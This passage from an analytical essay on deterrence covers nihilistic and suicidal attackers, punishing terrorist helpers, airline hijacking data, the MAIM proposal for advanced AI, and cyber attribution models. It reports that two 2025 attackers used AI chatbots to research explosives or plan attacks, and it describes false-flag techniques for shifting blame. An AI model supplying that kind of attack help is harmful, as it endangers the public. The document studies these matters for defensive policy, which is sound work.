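The category covers online communities that celebrate killing as well as people who act alone. Lawfare notes that the Anti-Defamation League identified at least four school shooters who had been active on the same website for images of murder and mutilation. Just Security argues that the definition is too broad yet misses much of the violence it is meant to describe. According to Lawfare, some scholars and journalists see the label as a distraction from white supremacist terrorism. Klippenstein doubts that terrorism is the right word when minors, some of them earlier victims of the same groups, carry out much of the violence.

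Another article in Lawfare calls the term an oxymoron, and the decision rule supports this objection. PolitiFact explains nihilism as the belief that all values are baseless, but someone who valued nothing would have a G of zero and no reason to attack. An attacker who wants society to collapse or strangers online to admire them values something. The category also does not depend on whether a person is willing to die, and many people in it may fear prison as much as anyone.

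In May 2025, a 25-year-old man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself and injuring four others. The FBI said he held nihilistic views, according to Michigan Public's *What we know about the Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* (2025), but that label fits him loosely. The Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support* describes his beliefs more exactly, as the view that nobody should be born without consenting to it and that not existing is best. That is a moral position, and he deliberately targeted a clinic that helps people have children. Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group committed to a view of this kind, but a man with similar beliefs has now attacked a building, though not humanity as a whole.

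### Suicidal attackers who used chatbots

Federal investigators found records showing that the Palm Springs bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. On New Year's Day 2025, four months before that bombing, a soldier killed himself in a vehicle that then exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, causing minor injuries to seven people. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that he used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. The local sheriff called this a "game-changer" and said it was the first such case he knew of in the United States.

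Neither case is strong evidence that AI will make suicidal attackers' attacks easier or more destructive. A person who uses a chatbot may not have needed it, and an ordinary search engine could have answered at least some of the soldier's questions. Some people still see these cases as an early sign of what suicidal attackers will do with more capable AI, arguing that such people already exist and that threats do not restrain them.

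The argument is still reasonable in principle, because only practical difficulties stop an attacker who doesn't fear retaliation. In the worked example, strong defenses leave an indifferent attacker with a 5 percent chance of success, and the attack is worth −5 to him. If AI raised that chance to 15 percent, the attack would be worth 5, and he would go ahead. With the same help, the attack would be worth −139 to an ordinary attacker, so the threat of punishment would still deter him.

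How much harm these people would do with a more powerful weapon depends on what they want. The Las Vegas soldier left notes calling the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and saying he needed to clear his mind of comrades he had lost and people he had killed. Officials said his writings showed he did not intend to kill anyone else, according to Catalini (2025) of the Associated Press. A more powerful weapon would have been no use to him. Most mass shooters also have narrower aims than general destruction, and about 70 percent of those in The Violence Project's data knew at least some of their victims. The number of mass shooters is therefore a poor estimate of Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. The Palm Springs bomber is more worrying because his beliefs would not obviously have led him to stop at one clinic.

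He may also have had help from someone who did fear punishment. Prosecutors charged another man, who they said shared his views, with supplying materials for the bomb. The other man flew to Europe four days after the attack, and Polish authorities detained him and sent him back. Cliffipedia's *2025 Palm Springs fertility clinic bombing* records that he died in custody that June, before any trial. If the charge was true, the threat of prison might have deterred someone involved in this attack, though it did not. An accomplice can also back out or go to the police. A chatbot cannot supply materials, but an attacker who gets his advice from one needs fewer people who might be deterred or give him away.

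## Making attacks fail and threatening what the attacker values

The man accused of supplying the Palm Springs bomber had reason to fear prison, even if the bomber himself was indifferent to punishment. Terrorist organizations depend on many people like this supplier, and several researchers argue that a government can deter an organization by threatening these people, even when nothing would deter its fighters. A government can also threaten the cause the fighters are willing to die for, or convince them that their deaths would achieve nothing.

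### Financiers, organizers and hosts

Davis and Jenkins (2002), in *Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism*, treated al-Qaeda as a system of leaders, lieutenants, financiers, recruiters, foot soldiers, preachers and sympathizers. They saw little prospect of deterring Osama bin Laden, but thought some of his backers might be deterred because they had wealth, families and reputations to lose. Wilner (2008), in *Global Counterterrorism*, made the same case for forgers, trainers and explosives experts, most of whom are unwilling to die for their jobs.

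If an attack needs five helpers and a threat has a 20 percent chance of deterring each one, all five will go ahead only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But this assumes that helpers who drop out can't be replaced. If the organizers can approach three candidates for each job, they will fill all five jobs about 96 percent of the time. Trager and Zagorcheva accept that a shortage of people limits modern terrorist networks only to some degree. Threats should therefore work best on people who are hard to replace, such as major donors.

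Trager and Zagorcheva also recommend threatening people early in a plot, when success is still uncertain. In the worked example, where the attacker has an even chance of success, the threat must be worth at least 40 to deter him. A threat worth only 10 would be enough to deter someone deciding whether to join a plot with a 20 percent chance of success. But early preparations are harder to detect, which lowers *a*, the chance of being identified.

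The main obstacle to punishing helpers is often political. Davis and Jenkins could easily list people to threaten, but found it hard to act against them because many of the measures were up to the governments of the countries where those people lived. After Palestinian militants hijacked the cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985, Italy released the leader of the group responsible. According to Trager and Zagorcheva, the United States was unwilling to accept the diplomatic consequences of changing Italy's mind. They argue that a government should sometimes accept such consequences even if one arrest doesn't justify them, because the punishment may deter others.

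Governments that shelter or support terrorists have territory and power to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva expect strong states to be able to deter them from supporting very large attacks, since the response would probably match the scale of the attack. Wilner thinks that overthrowing the Taliban in Afghanistan in 2001 made this danger clear to other governments. He adds that such threats work poorly against weak states, such as Somalia, because a government that does not control its territory may be unable to expel a terrorist group even if it fears the consequences.

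Wilner also counts capturing and killing individual members as a deterrent strategy, partly because qualified replacements may be hard to find. But removing a bomb-maker is incapacitation, and it deters only if other people then decide not to take his place.

These researchers disagree about terminology more than policy. Davis and Jenkins concluded that "deterrence" was too narrow for fighting terrorism and preferred "influence", which also covers persuasion and rewards. Wilner calls the distinction misleading because deterrence has always been a way of influencing people. In practice, a government can use threats and rewards on the same person.

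### Threatening the cause

A fighter willing to die for a cause may still give up a particular attack if it would harm that cause. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that strong commitment makes threats against a group's political goals more effective, because the more the group values those goals, the more it loses if a government puts them out of reach. The government may be able to do this without finding the group's members, for example by sending aid to their opponents or pressing other governments not to make concessions.

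Their main case is the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF), a rebel group that wanted greater autonomy for Muslims in the southern Philippines. According to intelligence sources, it had opened a training camp to foreign jihadists at bin Laden's request. The Philippine army overran its main base in 2000, but the group fought on. After September 11, the United States and the Philippines threatened to put the MILF on the American list of terrorist organizations, while peace talks gave it a chance to win some of its demands. In November 2002 the group promised to help arrest about 100 suspected members of al-Qaeda and Jemaah Islamiah, a Southeast Asian jihadist group. It later gave the army intelligence about other militants and kidnappers.

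This was possible because the MILF cared more about autonomy than about al-Qaeda's war with the United States, and the United States had little stake in autonomy. The United States could threaten to intervene in the local conflict and offer to stay out. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that a concession helps deterrence only if the government can take it back. Releasing prisoners, for example, gives the government no further leverage over the group.

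The case is good evidence that a committed group will respond to incentives, but weaker evidence that the threats caused the response, because they came alongside peace talks and a pledge of $30 million in American aid for the region. The MILF's compliance is also uncertain. In October 2003, nearly a year after the group made its promise, the American ambassador was still warning that the region would lose the aid unless the group cut its ties to Jemaah Islamiah.

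Trager and Zagorcheva contrast the MILF with Abu Sayyaf, a smaller group in the same region. In 2002 an operation by about 1,300 American and more than 3,000 Philippine troops killed several hundred Abu Sayyaf members, but most of the leaders survived, and the group moved to another island and carried out more bombings. This shows the limits of force, but not that bargaining would have worked better. Abu Sayyaf seemed mainly interested in ransom money, so there was less of a political cause to threaten.

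Trager and Zagorcheva concede that a government cannot deter a highly motivated group whose goals are exactly opposed to its own. In the case of the United States, they thought only parts of al-Qaeda fit this description. Such a group may stop attacking for a while, but only to prepare a larger attack.

### Trying to deter an enemy while destroying it

Deterrence offers the enemy something in return for restraint. Davis and Jenkins object that the United States had no such offer for al-Qaeda, which it was trying to eradicate. Wilner, who is otherwise more hopeful, also doubts that al-Qaeda's leaders could have believed the hunt for them would end if they stopped attacking.

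*Fencing in Warfare*, an article on threats in counterterrorism, gives two replies. A government can threaten other people involved in terrorism while it tries to destroy the core group. It can also deter particular acts during a war, which strategists call "intra-war deterrence".

Israel and the Lebanese group Hezbollah made an arrangement of this kind in 1996. Hezbollah agreed not to attack targets inside Israel, and Israel and its Lebanese allies agreed not to attack Lebanese civilians. The two sides kept fighting in southern Lebanon, but Trager and Zagorcheva judged about a decade later that the agreement had generally limited the conflict.

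In 2006 Hezbollah captured Israeli soldiers in a raid across the border, and Israel responded with a month-long war. Wilner quotes Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, as saying the group would not have carried out the raid if it had expected a war on that scale. Nasrallah may have said this partly to placate Lebanese who had suffered in the war. If he was sincere, Hezbollah had badly underestimated Israel's retaliation but was not indifferent to it. Wilner attributes this misjudgment partly to Israel's failure to explain what it would no longer tolerate.

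There is a similar disagreement about September 11. Davis and Jenkins call the attacks a profound failure of deterrence. Wilner replies that the United States had never made a credible threat against al-Qaeda, so there was no deterrence to fail. Trager and Zagorcheva report that the United States retaliated militarily only three times for some 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998. If bin Laden expected a weak response, the attacks don't show whether a stronger threat would have stopped him.

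### Why someone willing to die may refuse to die for nothing

Denial can deter attackers who do not fear retaliation. Davis and Jenkins write that terrorists may be willing to give their lives, "but not in futile attacks."

Suppose an attacker is indifferent to retaliation but counts his own death as a loss of 30 and success as a gain of 100. If the attack has a 50 percent chance of success, it is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to him, so he goes ahead. If defenses reduce that chance to 20 percent, the attack is worth 20 − 30 = −10, so he does not.

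Making an attack likely to fail deters an attacker only because he loses something by trying. If he lost nothing, even a 1 percent chance of success would be worth taking, and he could keep trying until he succeeded. He may lose his life, his savings or years of preparation. An organization also risks exposing its other members and losing a volunteer it could have used in a better attack.

A humiliating failure can be a loss in itself. Suppose an attacker values success at 100, loses nothing by the attempt itself, and would count a public failure as a loss of 20. At a 5 percent chance of success, the attack is worth (0.05 × 100) − (0.95 × 20) = −14, so he does not attack. Davis and Jenkins note that terrorists' power depends on whether people think they are winning. An attacker who wants to die and does not mind failing has little reason to be discouraged, although defenses might still stop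 him.

Stopping an attack and discouraging one are different effects. A hidden sensor that detects every bomb is an excellent defense but no deterrent, whereas a visible one may deter people even if it is broken.

Imperfect defenses can deter attacks. Davis and Jenkins distinguish a system with "open doors" from one that is unreliable at random. Suppose a government guards 80 percent of its buildings perfectly and leaves the rest open. An attacker who can tell which buildings are open is sure to succeed. If each building instead has an 80 percent chance of stopping him, his chance of success is 20 percent wherever he goes, and an attacker who must risk his life stays away. But random protection is much weaker when attackers risk little and can keep trying. Ten independent attempts, each with a 20 percent chance of success, give an 89 percent chance of at least one success.

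### What reduced airline hijackings

Governments have tried both denial and punishment against hijackers. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, assembled records of 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003. Their statistical analysis used 828 attempts from before 1986, for which they had fuller information. They measured the days between successive attempts and tested whether attempts became less frequent after governments introduced new measures, adjusting for factors including the year and recent successful hijackings.

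Their "metal detectors" measure combines three changes from early 1973. American airports installed metal detectors, police began guarding passenger checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to return or prosecute hijackers. The measure of harsher punishment is a 1970 law that made hijacking a crime in Cuba, where many hijackers wanted to go. They also looked at a 1972 American order to tighten passenger screening.

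Converted into percentages, their estimates of the change in the rate of new attempts are:

| Measure | Terrorist hijackings | Other hijackings |
|---|---|---|
| Cuban law, 1970 | 119% higher (not significant) | 13% lower (not significant) |
| Tighter screening, 1972 | 64% lower (not significant) | 2% lower (not significant) |
| Metal detectors, police and agreement with Cuba, 1973 | 47% lower (not significant) | 63% lower (significant) |

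Dugan and colleagues conclude that these policies reduced ordinary hijackings but not terrorist ones. The finding about terrorist hijackings is much less secure. The analysis included only 123 of them, and the estimate for 1973 is compatible with anything from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of 17 percent. Dugan and colleagues note that the difference between the two groups is weak evidence that terrorists responded less.

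Terrorists may also have seemed less responsive because of where they boarded rather than because of their motives. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where airports introduced the detectors first. The rate of all hijackings that began elsewhere fell by 48 percent after the 1973 measures, almost exactly the estimated fall for terrorist hijackings.

Attempts to divert planes to Cuba fell by about 34 percent after the Cuban law, a statistically significant drop. This is reasonable evidence that punishment deterred people who hoped to start a new life there. The law is a poor test of whether punishment deters terrorists in general, since it mattered little to anyone who was not going to Cuba. The drop provides little evidence about hijackers who plan to die, and the analysis ends 16 years before September 11.

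The fall in hijacking attempts after 1973 probably reflects both deterrence and prevention. The official data counted a hijacking only if the hijacker got past the security gates. A man caught at the gate with a gun would therefore be missing from the data, even though the metal detector had not deterred him. Dugan and colleagues did not try to separate the two effects.

Stopping one hijacker may still have discouraged others. New attempts became more frequent after several successful hijackings close together, but not after a series of attempts when successes and failures were counted together. For flights from American airports, the estimated chance that a hijacking would succeed fell from 30 to 5 percent after the 1973 measures, so there were fewer successes to imitate.

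### Moving to other targets

An attacker who gives up on one target may choose another. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler reported in 1993 that after airports introduced metal detectors, hijackings fell but other kinds of hostage-taking rose. Wilner asks whether tighter airport security after September 11 deterred terrorists or only changed their methods. After it became harder to carry blades and bombs onto planes, plotters in 2006 planned to use liquid explosives hidden in baby bottles. An E-IR article argues that defending particular targets works in the short term but that terrorist groups eventually turn to others.

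Trager and Zagorcheva conclude, more hopefully, that terrorism becomes less rewarding if defenses force terrorists to settle for targets they value less. In 1998, for example, al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania partly because buildings in the Middle East were better protected.

Suppose destroying a well-guarded embassy is worth 100 to an attacker but he has only a 10 percent chance of succeeding, while destroying an unguarded office is worth 40 and he has a 50 percent chance. The expected value of an attack is 10 for the embassy and 20 for the office. If an attempt uses resources he values at 15, the guards shift his attack from the embassy to the office. If he values those resources at 25, he attacks neither, although he would have attacked the embassy if it had been as easy to destroy as the office. Displacement therefore reduces the benefit of defenses without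 necessarily cancelling it. But a target that is worth less to the attacker may hold just as many people. The bombings in Kenya and Tanzania killed more than 200 people, most of them Africans.

### Superintelligence Strategy

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes managing advanced AI by using deterrence against rival states and other methods against terrorists. The paper is concerned with AI that is far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that controlled such a system might be able to dominate all the others, and a state that lost control of one would endanger everyone.

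Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if a government bids for dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project, with methods ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War threat of nuclear retaliation. MIRI tested this proposal in *Refining MAIM*. Despite the name, MAIM is mostly a threat of denial, because it deters a government by convincing it that the project will fail and its investment will be lost. To keep MAIM stable, they recommend making data centers more transparent, building them far from cities, and telling rivals in advance how a confrontation would escalate.

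Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting access to dangerous AI by "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Governments would track advanced chips, prevent smuggling, and make sure developers protect their models from theft. AI companies would build in safeguards to detect and block malicious use. These measures would work even on someone who did not care about retaliation, because they take away the means of attack. Their weakness is that they have to keep working against everyone who might misuse the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that open-weight models, which anyone can download, make this harder.

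A different danger is that sabotage, such as a strike on a data center, could start the war it was meant to prevent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that states may start a preventive war if they believe a rival's AI would give it world domination, especially if the rival cannot credibly promise not to use it that way. They see this as a reason not to race, and allow that carefully designed deterrence might help to prevent a race. But MAIM depends on the same kind of preventive attack. The threat of sabotage could also fail against a government in the cornered attacker's position. If its leaders were convinced that a rival would soon dominate them, they might continue their own project despite the risk of sabotage, or attack the rival's project first.

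## Attribution as a condition of deterrence

A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project with a cyberattack might be able to hide its role. If it expected to stay hidden, the threat of retaliation would do little to restrain it, however much it had to lose. In the decision rule, the chance of being identified (*a*) would be close to zero, and so would the value of the threat.

Attribution means establishing who carried out or sponsored an attack, with enough confidence to act on it. Cold War planners could mostly take it for granted, because a missile could have come from so few places. Attribution is much harder after a cyberattack, and would be harder if a smuggled nuclear bomb exploded, because investigators would have to trace the bomb from its debris. Most of the theory deals with cyberattacks, although anonymity is only one of the reasons researchers disagree about whether threats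 can deter them.

### Technical, political and public attribution

Technical attribution is tracing an attack to particular machines and people. Political attribution is deciding which government or organization to hold responsible, and public attribution is announcing the conclusion.

*Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* (Lin, 2016) illustrates the difficulty of attribution with an invented attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco. The commands arrive through a computer in Arkansas whose owner, an 84-year-old woman, has nothing to do with the attack. The man typing them is a Chinese citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian criminal gang. The gang's leader recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility but did not mention hacking.

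Computer forensics might lead investigators to Arkansas and then to Greece. They would probably need other evidence to identify the man, such as a question he had asked in an online forum. But even a complete account of who did what would not settle whether to blame the gang, Russia, China or Greece. A state may fail to stop hackers, or it may tolerate, encourage, direct or employ them, and governments have not agreed on how much involvement makes a state responsible. Rid and Buchanan argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that "attribution is what states make of it".

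Someone who only wants to stop the attack can block the computer in Arkansas, while a prosecutor needs to find the man in Greece. Deterrence depends mainly on finding whoever was behind him, because that person could otherwise hire someone else.

The party responsible for an intrusion is sometimes easier to identify than the individual hackers. Lin describes how the security company Mandiant investigated an espionage campaign that had been running since 2006. In 2013 it concluded with high confidence that the hackers belonged to a particular unit of the Chinese army, but it was much less sure of their names. The hackers worked through networks in Shanghai, where the unit was based, and stole from industries that China considered strategic.

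Deciding to name an attacker publicly is separate from identifying one, and Egloff and Smeets (2023), in *Publicly Attributing Cyber Attacks*, stress that it involves trade-offs. An accusation can shame the attacker and win over allies, but it also leads people to ask for evidence, which may expose secret sources, and for retaliation, which the government may not want. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, compared 164 official accusations: 109 from the United States, 32 from Germany, 17 from Australia and 6 from Japan. These counts are weak evidence of how well each country traces attacks, since a government may know who attacked it without accusing anyone.

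### How sure a government has to be

According to Lin, a government deciding whether to retaliate asks whether the decision is reasonable given everything it knows, including what it has learned from spies and intercepted messages. It does not follow the rules of a criminal court, which convicts only on proof beyond reasonable doubt and may refuse to hear evidence that the police obtained improperly. A government usually wants more confidence before a military strike than before a diplomatic protest, and more before acting against a powerful country than against a weak one. Even the International Court of Justice ruled in 1949 that a state could rely more on circumstantial evidence when the direct proof was in territory that another state controlled.

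Many people nevertheless expect courtroom proof. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, one security expert objected that the evidence should have been strong enough to use in court. Such doubts can weaken deterrence even if the government is certain. An attacker may expect investigators to identify him but also expect skeptical allies or a skeptical public to prevent retaliation. That expectation lowers *r* rather than *a* in the decision rule.

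### What the attacker believes

Good investigators deter an attacker only if he expects them to find him. In 2010 William Lynn, the American deputy secretary of defense, said that a missile comes with a return address but a computer virus generally does not. In 2012 Leon Panetta, then secretary of defense, announced significant advances in tracing cyberattacks and warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. Even if he was exaggerating, the announcement could have deterred attackers who believed him.

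Research on ordinary crime suggests that people often fail to notice how well the authorities enforce the law. Kleck, Sever and colleagues (2005), in *Missing Link in General Deterrence Research*, asked 1,500 residents of 54 large urban counties how certain, severe and swift punishment was for four serious crimes, then compared the answers with the actual figures. Of 20 estimates of the effect of actual punishment on people's beliefs, 17 were not significant, two were significant in the expected direction, and one was significant in the opposite direction. Kleck and Barnes (2013), in *Deterrence and Macro-Level Perceptions of Punishment Risks*, found that the average beliefs of counties were generally no more closely related to actual punishment than the beliefs of individuals were.

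Most of these residents were presumably not planning a robbery and had no reason to find out. A government planning a cyberattack can have its intelligence officers study how earlier attackers were caught, so its estimate is probably better, though a lone hacker may be more like the residents.

An attacker can be deterred even if he thinks he will probably not be caught. In the worked example, a 25 percent chance of identification was enough. Lin points out that attackers can rarely be sure of staying hidden, because they may not know which of their past mistakes gave them away. If they switch to new tools to avoid recognition, they may make new mistakes.

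### False alarms, missed attacks and mistaken blame

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) presents a mathematical model of a defender who must decide whom to punish on uncertain evidence. In the model, the defender can err by perceiving an attack that never happened (a false alarm), missing a real one (a detection failure) or blaming the wrong attacker (a misidentification).

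Their example of a false alarm comes from August 2018, when the Democratic National Committee learned of a website that imitated the login page of its voter database. Fearing an attack, the committee contacted federal law enforcement. Barrow (2018), in *Hacking attempt into Democrat voter files was actually a phishing test*, reported that a company hired by Michigan Democrats had built the site to test the party's security, and that nobody had told the national committee.

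Stuxnet, a computer worm, is their example of a detection failure. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz for more than a year, while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. European security researchers eventually found the worm spreading around the world and saw that it would do damage only in conditions specific to Natanz. Until then, Iran could not retaliate because it did not know it had been attacked.

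Misidentifying the attacker is a danger when an attack happens during a crisis. In February 1998 intruders broke into at least 11 American military computer systems while the United States was sending marines to the Persian Gulf for a possible confrontation with Iraq. According to the National Security Archive (2023), investigators traced the intrusions through a network in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. After three weeks they identified the intruders as two teenagers in California, guided by an older teenager in Israel. The episode became known as Solar Sunrise.

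Baliga and colleagues write that the investigation initially attributed the intrusions to Iraq, and that the United States even sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. This may overstate how firmly officials believed Iraq was responsible. John Hamre, then deputy secretary of defense, said that after about a week they thought the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but could not be sure because of the overseas connection. Kozaryn (1998) reported his account the following month in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*.

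Sometimes the attacker wants the defender to blame someone else. Shortly before the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, a worm disabled some of the organizers' computer systems. American authorities concluded that Russian military intelligence had carried out the attack using North Korean internet addresses. Kaspersky Lab's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reported that the worm's creator had also planted false evidence in it. The company's research site, Securelist, explained that this evidence was a technical fingerprint copied from the software of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea.

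ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018) records that American intelligence sources had blamed Russia for the 2018 Olympics hack by late February, within three weeks of the attack. Official public accusations could take much longer; Britain's came in October 2020, according to CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case summary from a cyber defense center associated with NATO. The case doesn't support a Kaspersky researcher's claim, reported in Reuters' *Olympics hack highlights emerging 'false flags' threat*, that attribution was "getting impossible".

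### How the model works

The model has one defender and several potential attackers, and it proceeds in five steps:

1. At most one potential attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and he decides whether to take it.
2. The defender receives a signal, which stands for all the evidence about what happened. The signal is noisy, meaning that the same evidence can follow attacks by different people, or no attack at all.
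3. The defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty.
4. The defender retaliates against a suspect if the benefit is greater than the expected cost of a mistake.
5. Each potential attacker anticipates all this when deciding whether to attack.

The third step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. If there are no false alarms, the probability that suspect *i* is guilty is

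**βᵢ = pᵢπᵢ / (p₁π₁ + p₂π₂ + … + pₙπₙ)**

where pᵢ is the chance that *i* attacks when he can, and πᵢ is the chance that an attack by him would produce this signal. The defender's belief therefore depends on each suspect's habits as well as on the evidence. When false alarms are possible, the formula also has to allow for the chance that nobody attacked.

In the fourth step, the defender gains *y* by retaliating but loses 1 if the suspect is innocent. Retaliation is worthwhile if *y* > 1 − β. A defender with a *y* of 0.4 therefore has to be more than 60 percent sure of the suspect's guilt. If the loss from punishing an innocent party were 20 times the gain from retaliating, *y* would be 0.05 and the defender would have to be more than 95 percent sure. This is one possible reason courts demand more proof than governments do.

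The attacker's choice depends on *x*, his gain from attacking divided by his loss from retaliation. He attacks if *x* is greater than the amount by which attacking raises his chance of being punished. In the worked example, the ordinary attacker gains 40 before retaliation and would lose 200 from it, so his *x* is 0.2. He attacks only if doing so raises his chance of punishment by less than 20 percentage points. The increase matters rather than the total chance because a defender who acts on false alarms may punish him even if he does nothing.

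### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

Suppose there are two suspects, A and B, and no false alarms. Evidence pointing to B appears 80 percent of the time when B attacks, and 20 percent of the time when A does. The defender retaliates only if at least 60 percent sure. When the evidence points to B, the outcome depends on how often A attacks:

| A's attacks for each attack by B | Chance that B is guilty | Defender's response to B |
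|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | retaliates |
| 2 | 67% | retaliates |
| 4 | 50% | does not retaliate |
| 8 | 33% | does not retaliate |

If both attack equally often, B is guilty with probability 0.8. If A attacks four times as often as B, the probability falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 4 × 0.2) = 0.5, and the defender spares B, even though the evidence is just as good and B's behavior hasn't changed.

B can now attack with less fear of retaliation, but the more often it attacks, the more suspicious it looks. If B increased its attacks by half while A's stayed the same, the defender would again be 60 percent sure and ready to retaliate. This limit on how much attackers encourage one another helps explain why the model has only one equilibrium, meaning one combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own.

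Baliga and colleagues prove that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack at least as often as before. They also find that an attacker who can imitate others will, other things being equal, prefer to imitate aggressive ones and those whose attacks are easy to recognize. Russia's decision to imitate North Korea, which the United States had blamed for the Sony attack, fits this prediction. It shows that Russia wanted to hide behind a more obvious suspect, but not that Russia would have attacked less without one. Baliga and colleagues do suggest, however, that North Korean and Iranian activity made Russia more aggressive.

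### What indifferent attackers do to everyone else's incentives

Attacking can raise a person's chance of punishment by at most 100 percentage points. An attacker whose *x* is above 1 gains more from attacking than he would lose from certain retaliation, so he attacks whenever he can. Some of these attackers are determined and have a great deal to lose. An attacker indifferent to retaliation loses almost nothing from it, so even a small gain makes his *x* very large.

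In the model, such an attacker does harm beyond his own attacks, because he makes other suspects look less guilty. If A is indifferent to retaliation, punishing him whenever the evidence points to him does not reduce his attacks, and B still looks less guilty because A is also a suspect. A few people whom no threat can deter may therefore weaken deterrence against others who fear punishment.

The same reasoning gives a defender another reason to stop indifferent attackers by denial or incapacitation. If A could no longer attack, the defender could be certain that B was responsible for any attack. The benefit depends on how easily an attack by one could be mistaken for an attack by the other. A foreign government could not pass off its attack as the work of a suicidal school shooter, but it might be able to blame a biological attack on an apocalyptic group that had such a weapon.

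Baliga and colleagues also consider a defender who can commit in advance to retaliating more than it would later want to. This commitment reduces attacks, but the defender should direct the extra threats at attackers who are close to changing their minds or whose attacks are easy to attribute, rather than simply at the most aggressive. Extra threats against someone who always attacks would achieve nothing. The defender also should not necessarily retaliate more on weak evidence, because once strong threats have deterred most attacks, a larger share of weak signals will be false alarms.

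### How better attribution can weaken deterrence

A defender who gets better at recognizing some attacks may become less willing to act on evidence of others. Baliga and colleagues imagine that the United States discovers code that only North Korea uses. Finding that code after a suspected attack would prove North Korea's guilt, but its absence would make any other evidence look more like a false alarm.

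In one example, North Korea's gain from an attack is a third of what it would lose from retaliation, and the United States has to be at least 50 percent sure that North Korea was responsible before it retaliates.

| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack leaves conclusive evidence | 0% | 25% |
| Chance that an attack leaves only ambiguous evidence | 75% | 50% |
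| Chance of ambiguous evidence when there is no attack | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of retaliation after ambiguous evidence | 67% | 33% |
| How often North Korea attacks | 25% | 33% |

Before the discovery, North Korea attacks 25 percent of the time, and ambiguous evidence leaves the United States exactly 50 percent sure. If North Korea kept attacking at that rate after the discovery, ambiguous evidence would leave the United States only 40 percent sure, so it would not retaliate. The United States would then punish only the 25 percent of attacks that produce conclusive evidence, which is too few to deter North Korea. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until ambiguous evidence is again enough to justify retaliation.

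Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender then blames the wrong party. In another invented example, Iran faces possible attacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only if it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of Israeli attacks but recognizes the rest. It then learns to detect the missing third, but they look like Saudi attacks. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive, but now it is right only 38 percent of the time, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia begins to attack at every opportunity. Because some Saudi attacks look Israeli, this increase reduces Iran's confidence in evidence against Israel from 76 to 62 percent. Iran then stops retaliating altogether, and Israel also attacks whenever it can.

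Better attribution can still help. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence. So does detecting more attacks, if the defender identifies the newly detected attackers correctly or if detection improves without changing whom the evidence points to. Better evidence also makes retaliation more accurate, which may be worth having even if attacks increase.

In Baliga and colleagues' model, giving a defender a milder way to retaliate can weaken deterrence, because a defender who is unsure whom to blame may use it instead of a harsher one. Adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence in the model. But Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, including the danger of making the first use of nuclear weapons seem normal.

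### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. Baliga and colleagues expect similar results if attackers know this only imperfectly, but an improvement that attackers never notice could not make them bolder. The surveys by Kleck and colleagues give reason to doubt that every attacker would notice. A defender may also try to influence what attackers believe. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) studied a defender who can send signals about its ability to retaliate. The signals sometimes deter the attacker, but in one equilibrium the defender does better by luring the attacker into attacking more.

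The model also assumes that the defender would want to retaliate if it knew who was guilty. A real government might know who attacked and still hold back for fear of a larger war. Real governments also attack as well as defend, so a country punished by mistake may strike back, or it may do nothing because it doesn't know who hit it. Baliga and colleagues suggest that mistaken attribution might therefore spread a conflict in some cases and contain it in others.

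The model leaves out any interest attackers have in what happens to others, and this is its most important omission for apocalyptic attackers. Baliga said in Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018) that someone who wanted a war between the United States and China would have "every reason" to make an attack look Chinese. Such an attacker would count retaliation against the wrong country as a success. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, who reportedly hoped to start a world war, might have seen it that way. A government that retaliates on weak evidence gives such a person a better chance of getting what he wants. A high standard of proof therefore works against him as a form of denial, though it may embolden attackers who only want to escape punishment.

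## Tracing a nuclear or biological attack to its source

If a nuclear bomb destroyed part of a city and nobody claimed responsibility, the victim's government would face great pressure to retaliate before it knew whom to blame. Investigators would try to find out who set off the bomb and where it came from. The source may matter more for deterrence, because no terrorist group can produce its own fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a nuclear explosion requires. The people who used the bomb might be indifferent to retaliation, but the state that supplied it probably would not be.

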